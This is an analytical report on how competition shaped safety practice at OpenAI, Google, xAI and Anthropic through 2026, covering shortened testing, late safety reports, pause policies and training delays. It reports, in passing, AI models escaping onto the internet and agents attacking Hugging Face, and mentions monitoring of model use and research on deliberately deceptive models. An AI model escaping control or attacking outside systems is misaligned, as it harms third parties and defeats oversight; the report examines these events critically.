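OpenAI paused training both times after a model escaped. On 6 September its chief scientist, Pachocki, warned that labs couldn't safely continue at full speed "for much longer", and OpenAI kept training until a model got onto the internet two weeks later. If the chief scientist's opinion didn't stop the work, a tester's probably wouldn't have either, although Pachocki hadn't asked for an immediate halt.

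OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Another attack on an outside company could have brought lawsuits and new laws, and it could have frightened investors shortly before a share sale. In November California did sue OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

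An incident stops a training run only if somebody notices it, understands it and persuades the people in charge. After the Indian test of Bing, the joint safety board reportedly did nothing to stop a wider release. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped its most important work within days. Safety specialists presumably contributed to that decision, even if the incident gave them an argument they had lacked.

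OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of their influence. The company's own tests, rather than an attack on an outsider, revealed the fault, and it gave up a planned release. But those tests came after two escapes, when OpenAI's leaders were unusually worried. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI held back a model after a year without incidents, while a rival was about to release a better one.

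Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some feared that commercial interests and competition would affect release decisions, according to Inc. Russia. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman has said safety, not business pressure, must set the pace.

The pauses were also short. Gan's model suggests labs would need years of extra time, while OpenAI had eleven days and used them mainly to repair its own security. Superalignment's job was to research how to control much more capable systems, which takes longer than that and needs a steady supply of computing power that a pause after an accident doesn't provide.

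## Shorter testing and late safety reports at OpenAI, Google and xAI

A lab can keep all its safety staff and still give them too little time. OpenAI's Preparedness team was intact in May 2024, when it had about a week to test GPT-4o. Comparing when labs test, release and report on their models is therefore another way to look for the effects of competition, regardless of how their safety teams are organized.

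### How a lab tests a model

OpenAI set out its procedure in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. The framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice create a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could open up a new way of causing severe harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

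OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached one of these levels. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, testers use its strongest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses requests, which developers may have to make specially. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for a "deep dive", in which experts attack the model, outside evaluators run their own tests, or scientists check in a laboratory whether its advice on biology works. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and OpenAI publishes the main results in the system card.

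A lab can finish automated tests sooner by using more computers, but testing that relies on people is harder to speed up. Experts need time to learn a new model's weak points, outside evaluators need secure access, and laboratory experiments cannot be rushed. Tests on the final version conflict most directly with a launch date because they cannot start until training ends.

In an invented example, automated tests take 2 days, expert attacks 10 and outside evaluation 15, and all three start when the model is ready. The lab then needs 3 days to study the results and 7 to fix problems and test again, so the process takes 15 + 3 + 7 = 25 days. Making the automated tests instant would save no time, because the lab would still have to wait for the outside evaluation. Dropping the outside evaluation would save 5 days, and dropping the expert attacks as well would save 13 in total. The lab could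 instead start the slow tests earlier, on an unfinished version, but further training might change what the model can do.

Testers in a hurry are also more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that the model doesn't have. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

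### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that rivalry helped set the date. The Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that testers squeezed the safety evaluations into one week to meet a deadline set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One person familiar with the matter said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that nobody knew at that point whether the model was safe to release.

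A representative of the Preparedness team defended the tests, though not the schedule, saying a week had been enough to complete them. His team had done practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed a fallback plan with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

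The fallback plan makes the party look less damning, since OpenAI could have celebrated the earlier version. It also gave the testers a better chance of being heard, because OpenAI could have responded to a bad result by launching a somewhat worse version on schedule. But the plan depended on finding the bad result within a week, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the findings.

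OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. The team's representative said his colleagues did not want to repeat the experience.

### From months to days

Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a brief personal summary of the Financial Times article, adds that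 testers often worked on earlier versions instead of the final model.

The comparison with GPT-4 makes past testing look slightly better than it was. Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed it, and months of testing don't protect people who are already using the model. GPT-4 was also a bigger step than many later releases, and a lab that releases several models a year can't reasonably spend six months testing each small improvement.

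OpenAI responded by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on its safety tests, said the company had struck a good balance, according to The Decoder. Four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published its new framework. In the accompanying post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. It said experts would still do in-depth reviews to make sure the automated tests measured the right things.

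That is sensible for minor updates. But in the invented schedule, the big time savings came from leaving people out of the testing, which the framework allows. If a model stays below the preset scores, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend taking no further action. A flaw in the automated tests could then go unnoticed, because the experts who might have spotted it never see the model.

Both summaries link the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with its rivals, though neither quotes an executive making that link. The GPT-4o case is stronger evidence of commercial pressure, because OpenAI's leaders chose the launch date first and the testers had to fit their work into the remaining time. A company without close competitors could also set unrealistic deadlines, but it would have less to lose by postponing them.

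### Reports that came after the model

Labs' broken promises on reporting are easier to see than those on testing, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its safety report. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on major new models more powerful than any then available. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

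| Model or product | First available | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's deep research tool | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 (short version) | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

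In its post on the new framework, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", citing GPT-4o and deep research as examples. But it had published both of those reports weeks or months after the releases.

Google attracted the most criticism, partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro was by many accounts the best model in the world when it was released. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that Google's announcement didn't mention safety. On 2 April 2025 the company told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Two weeks later it published a six-page model card with few details of its safety tests.

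Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, said Google had either released its most powerful model before it finished testing it or adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full release. He described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) supports his second explanation. In it, Google promised one detailed technical report per model family, after general availability, along with separate reports on dangerous capabilities. It published the detailed report in late June, three months after people could first use the model. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate".

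If Google had finished its tests, we can infer little from the report's delay about how carefully it tested. The delay still matters to outsiders, who could not check the company's claim during the weeks when many people were first trying the model.

### Calling a model experimental

Google mainly defended the release by calling it experimental. It planned to publish the card when the model became generally available, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch article. Jen Gennai had argued similarly about Bard in 2023, saying that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead.

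People could use the Gemini preview through Google's own websites, and the company was also making the model widely available to American college students. A trial with a limited number of users is a good way to find faults, but this release was wider. The preview label makes no difference to someone who wants help with a weapon. The defence also doesn't explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available, had no card either.

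Google was also slow to explain the role of outside evaluators. In April it wouldn't say whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model, although it had promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders took part. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of a breach of trust. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google then confirmed the institute had tested Gemini 2.5. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, which would make the "experimental" label irrelevant.

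Competition is one plausible cause of the delay. Nolan and Kahn also mention the new Trump administration, which had rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI and wanted lighter regulation. Companies had less reason to fear the government if they broke a promise made to the Biden administration.

Google didn't always put speed first. In May 2025 it announced Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini considers several hypotheses before it answers. It wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice because the mode was at the frontier. The announcement came a month after the row over the missing card, so criticism may have influenced the decision to take more time.

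### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because it was "not a frontier model." The company's o3 and o4-mini models, which it released with a report that same week, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

The wording of the White House promise supports OpenAI, since it covered only models that went beyond the state of the art. But the company also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have held it back. Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had passed that level. A lab could also use the same excuse for almost any product, as long as it had a better one.

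xAI couldn't easily make the same argument about Grok 4, because Elon Musk presented it as the smartest AI in the world. The company released it in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card six weeks after the launch.

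Staff at rival labs have an interest in making xAI look careless, and OpenAI had taken twice as long as xAI to report on GPT-4o. Still, xAI explained itself less than Google or OpenAI did. As a young company trying to catch up with both, it fits the profile of a lab that skimps on caution, but no executive has said on the record that a report would have delayed the launch.

### If a rival is less careful

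OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level for that risk without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lower safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

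Kahn and Nolan describe OpenAI as willing to consider releasing a "critical risk" model once a competitor has released a similar one. The text is stricter than that, because it requires OpenAI to keep some safeguards in every case. The clause also doesn't permit OpenAI to test less. To use it, OpenAI would need good tests to show that the overall risk had barely changed.

The case for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less when people can easily get the same help elsewhere. A model that refuses dangerous requests will also sometimes refuse a doctor or a security engineer with a good reason to ask. And if OpenAI is going to respond to its rivals anyway, it is better for everyone to know the rules in advance. Some governance experts praised the company for this openness.

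A hypothetical example shows how the condition on overall risk might work. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 60% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 95%. If success with each model is independent, an attacker who tries both has a 1 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 43% chance of getting help from at least one. If OpenAI lowers its figure to 80%, that chance rises to 1 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 52%. OpenAI would still be much stricter than its rival, but it would have increased the overall risk. Under its own rules, it should keep its safeguards at 95% unless it decides that an increase of nine percentage points isn't "meaningful".

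If the same attackers defeat both models, however, anyone who gets past OpenAI's safeguards could have used the rival's model anyway. The attacker's chance then stays at 40% whatever OpenAI does, so lowering the safeguards would do no harm. Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between, and OpenAI itself estimates where.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI. The best objection is that the least careful lab ends up setting the standard. If several labs had such clauses, one careless release could let all the others lower their safeguards to just above its level, and a second could let them go lower again. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it.

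The clause resembles the middle zone of the two-lab example, where each lab does best to copy the other. Retaliation can deter competitors from cheating if it hurts the cheater. But much of the harm from retaliation here would fall on the victims of an attack, so the threat may not deter a careless rival.

### Testing and reporting in 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to OpenAI's April 2025 post on the framework, although OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the text before any model became Critical. OpenAI had also promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

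OpenAI can answer that it specified them elsewhere. On 18 August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which sets stricter security rules for work on Astra and describes the work that remained paused until it met them. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that it needed to go beyond the current framework and promised to revise it. It had not yet done so when it began releasing Astra on 3 September.

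Some experts thought OpenAI should have acted earlier. They told Fortune (2026) in July that the two models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed a threshold at which the framework required a pause. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, and the other was an unreleased model other than Astra.

OpenAI spent at least 25 days assessing Astra's hacking abilities, from 7 August, when it said it couldn't rule out the Critical level, to 1 September, when it rated the model. That compares well with the week it spent testing GPT-4o, but it covered only one category of risk, in a model that already looked dangerous. OpenAI also started monitoring all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Its earlier monitoring took much less because it covered only the work OpenAI considered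 riskiest.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. Spreading out the reviews makes testing harder to cut short to meet a launch date, and it leaves time to fix problems found during research.

Other labs' records in 2026 were mixed. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day it released its first Mythos-class model to the public. Meta delayed a Muse model over safety concerns but hasn't published what its testers found. Neither case shows how long testers had to examine the models, which labs seldom state in full in their system cards.

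Late reports now also carry a legal risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how it complies with this law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The California law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a lab can no longer avoid the reporting duty just because it has a better model of its own. Labs may still be able to use the "experimental" excuse in some cases, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The law also sets no minimum time for testing, so a lab could comply by rushing its tests in a week and publishing the report on time.

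## Anthropic: the promise to pause, its removal and the training delay of 2026

Anthropic has kept its safety staff, so its case can show how competition affects a lab's rules when the staff stay, but not why a company lays them off. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 and said they wanted to put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise for cases in which it had no significant lead over a rival, but it still delayed a training run later that year.

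### The promise of 2023

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if its models were about to reach an AI Safety Level before the matching safeguards were ready, it would pause training until they were. The idea of sorting models into levels was borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the chatbots of 2023. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of acting on their own, and it required stronger protection against misuse and theft.

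Whether Anthropic had to pause depended on its own readiness, regardless of its position relative to competitors. The promise had value to outsiders because a pause could have made Anthropic lose a lead. The promise also meant that a bad test result could stop the company's most important work, at least until Anthropic rewrote the policy.

There is a respectable case for rewriting such policies often. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, compares them to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. He argues that mature research on AI risk could take decades, so companies should try imperfect rules now and fix what goes wrong.

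His defence is most convincing when a company has learned something new about the risks or the safeguards. It is weaker when rivals have caught up, because their progress does not make a model without adequate safeguards any less dangerous.

### Version 3.0

The third version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

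Suppose tests show that the next model needs safeguards that will take three months to build. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have stopped training stronger models for those three months. Version 3.0 allows it to continue training them if a rival is a few weeks behind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, writes that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exception could apply most of the time, depending on what Anthropic considers a significant lead.

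Anthropic's reason was that a lab which holds back alone lets less responsible developers gain ground. The two-lab example partly supports this, because a careful lab with a fast rival gets the worst result of all unless its loss from a disaster would be almost 19 times the prize.

The best reply is that a promise to pause matters most when a rival is close, because a lab is then most tempted to take risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes more risk the smaller its lead, and version 3.0 allows Anthropic to do much the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly. A promise that lapses when rivals speed up gives them much less reason to slow down.

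Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for weakening a safety rule, so readers don't have to infer the motive from the timing. At Microsoft, that motive was established only through a leaked recording. Anthropic's rule change doesn't by itself show that the company has trained a model it would previously have held back.

### Why a careful lab would want to lead

The new policy rests on an older argument, which Amodei sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so one lab's refusal wouldn't prevent it. How dangerous the technology is depends on how its developers train, test and guard it, and a careful lab can therefore reduce the danger by taking part.

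The lab needs advanced models to develop better methods. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, present a plan to build a version of Claude that deliberately deceived its users, to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Researchers can't learn much about this from a model too weak to deceive anyone.

The lab then has to get its rivals to adopt what it has learned, a process Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy published safety methods, and they have to compete for staff who care about safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

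A leading company has more influence of this kind, so a careful lab should try to stay in front. But Amodei adds that a lab that isn't leading can still influence others, though less strongly, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley illustrates the argument with hypothetical numbers. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when another lab does, he argues that stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic.

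The size of the benefit depends on Anthropic's chance of winning. If three labs are equally likely to win, the chance of a good outcome is (80 + 60 + 60)/3 = 66.7%. If Anthropic drops out, that chance falls to 60%. Taking part therefore adds 6.7 percentage points.

But another strong competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the extra haste lowers each lab's chance of success by more than 6.7 percentage points, the world would be safer without Anthropic, even if Anthropic is the most careful of the three. The argument for staying ahead therefore holds only if Anthropic is better than its rivals and doesn't speed them up too much.

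In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that Anthropic causes other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he doubts that matching them would make up for the extra speed.

### The same argument at every lab

The leaders of OpenAI and Google could each give their own lab the 80% and everyone else the 60%. At most one of the three labs could be right about the figures, but all three would conclude that they should keep racing, even if none were greedy or reckless.

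This is close to what happened. Fear of who else might build AGI first also helped motivate the founders of OpenAI and xAI. Google has made a similar argument about countries, that democracies should lead in AI.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said Anthropic fully understood the danger but was locked in a race because its leaders "believe no one else will act responsibly", according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

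A lab known for worrying about AI's dangers may also make building AI look respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira as saying that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Albergotti himself thinks the fears of Anthropic's leaders are sincere.

A claim that every lab can make may still be true of one of them. To find out which, outsiders would have to see what each lab does when caution would put it at a disadvantage.

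### Zarkesh's letter

The most detailed criticism from a former employee is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) by Shaya Zarkesh. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning, later led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing the letter. The letter is dated 26 November, and Zarkesh updated it on 1 December. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) gives 1 December as the publication date.

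Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's leaders care about the world and that this is part of the problem, because people who believe their lab is the one most likely to do good can justify almost any compromise that keeps it ahead. According to him, Anthropic's strategy changed as a result. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as desirable.

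In his view, safety policies also gave way to competition. His examples are the removal of the promise to pause and a dispute over "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't keep customers' data. Anthropic decided to end the arrangement, then reversed the decision.

He believes Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward, pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and giving Chinese developers models to learn from through distillation (training one model on another's answers).

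He also thinks that Anthropic's justification gives it a reason to distrust its rivals, because its case for staying ahead weakens as its opinion of them improves. With the invented figures, if Anthropic's leaders raised their estimate of the other labs from 60% to 75%, the benefit of taking part would fall from 6.7 points to 1.7, and very little extra haste would then cancel it.

That distrust, Zarkesh writes, has made cooperation harder both within the United States and with China. Any agreement to slow down will contain ambiguities, even with outside evaluators, so each lab must trust the others to respect the agreement's spirit. He regards OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity scores as a real act of good faith, though he admits that OpenAI may expect a limit based on those scores to favour it. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among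 Rival Labs* (2026) applies this to the Race to the Top, suggesting that a good example may have little effect on labs that don't trust the one setting it.

His claim that Anthropic sped up the race is hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the company. Events at its rivals fit the claim. Google's leaders called for faster work when OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead in coding, and OpenAI narrowed its efforts as Anthropic overtook it in revenue. But OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would have raced one another anyway, so Anthropic can have caused only part of the acceleration.

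His account of how his colleagues think deserves some weight because he was one of them. He says he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. His current view may also be motivated, since someone who has resigned on principle has a reason to think the resignation was justified.

Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its alignment research, transparency and recent sacrifices. The company doesn't appear to have answered the letter publicly. Amodei's second essay, published four days after the letter's original date, discusses the same tension between leading and accelerating. He admits many mistakes but thinks the company's record supports the strategy.

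### From an employees' letter to a plan

In July 2026 employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and linked to the letter. The order of events suggests that employees influenced how he presented the idea, and possibly what he decided.

Amodei gave two other reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since about the summer, AI had been improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and he wrote that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic. In 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, he thought a slowdown made little sense. By 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

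Amodei's plan had three steps. First, labs would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but made any slowdown depend on others.

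The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). This is a good example of the Race to the Top, because a lab's main rival matched its commitment within hours. But Mowshowitz thinks neither lab has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have designs to protect.

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check the estimate.

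In November, Axios reported on fears that competition would affect release decisions at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Those fears evidently persisted even though Anthropic had kept a safety team and its founders had left OpenAI to put safety first.

### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if safety hasn't improved enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

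Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half the gap between American labs, but only about 23% of a six-month lead over Chinese developers and 12% of a 12-month lead. By these figures, Anthropic was risking its position against OpenAI and Google far more than the American lead over China.

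Anthropic may lose less than six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues inside the company, and Amodei expects it to make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI also lost time to its own pauses that autumn, so Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI may change by less than six weeks. On LessWrong, another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, and no public information rules that out.

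On the other hand, METR's estimate makes the delay look like a greater sacrifice. A lab that improves twice as fast as it did a year earlier gives up as much progress in six weeks as it would have given up in 12 weeks back then.

Anthropic also kept selling improved models, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But it has since paused the general release of new advanced models while it works on safety and security, according to Scripps News. It had already held back Mythos from February to June that year, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Anthropic could otherwise have released Mythos in February, that four-month delay was a bigger sacrifice than the six-week one.

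### More than 100 people

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

A company that cared only about speed would not move these employees to safety work. They know how to build better models, so moving them slows Anthropic's progress more than hiring 100 new safety specialists would. The move may also help safety more, because they know how the models they are trying to secure were built.

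However, Anthropic would have reason to do some of the work even if it had no concern for the public. It has set up restricted computing clusters to keep outsiders from stealing its model weights, and plans to protect its research methods in the same way. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Stolen weights could help terrorists or hostile governments, but they would also help competitors. The number of people who went to alignment would therefore be better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to put safety before profit than the total.

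Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to keep training when a rival is close, yet the company delayed a run in what Amodei describes as a close race. Anthropic therefore still showed restraint after removing the promise, but that restraint now depends on what its leaders think at the time. They could decide against a delay next time without breaking a public commitment.

### Fourteen days

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. During those 14 days, it can use the model for safety, security and alignment work once it has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. He wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

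In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) thinks even a two-week delay could break the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving its successor. Researchers would have some time to study the model first. Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to superintelligence, considers the wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when only stopping would be safe.

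Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous capabilities are six generations of Claude away. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, which is at least close to the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because Anthropic can use older models to keep improving its next one while it waits.

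The exemption for safety work is sensible but hard to enforce. Research on getting a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work, and that Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days.

Amodei agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching safeguards. But a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on in October, was weaker. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and it would have had to show an imminent danger of damage above $1 billion, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state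 laws. Anthropic soon said it would revise that part, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The company may have changed its mind in those six weeks, or the draft may have reflected what it thought Congress would pass.

### The prospectus and the share price

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record. Amodei's essay came out 11 days later, but the company had already disclosed the delay to investors in its prospectus of 26 October. Tech Trenches quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic had "recently" decided to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month".

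In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports a further warning that Anthropic's models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safeguards in place.

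Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. That sounds very different from an essay about limiting self-improvement, but the two are compatible if Anthropic wants a limit that binds everyone and intends to keep pace with its rivals until there is one. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

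Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. But Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its prospectus, and a big index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. At most, it suggests that they didn't expect six weeks to do the company much harm.

The prospectus is nevertheless the best public evidence that the delay is real. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus, while an essay carries less legal risk. Anthropic also described the delay there as a possible cost before Amodei presented it to the public as a sign of responsibility. But both accounts come from Anthropic, and outsiders never saw the original date for the training run.

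Amodei admitted a similar problem in September, when he wrote of Anthropic's reports on its models that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The evaluators now working inside the company could help by reporting when pre-training began, what Anthropic had improved by then and whether it kept new models out of capability research for 14 days. The public would then not have to rely only on the company's own account.

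## What studies measure about competition, ethics teams and safety practice

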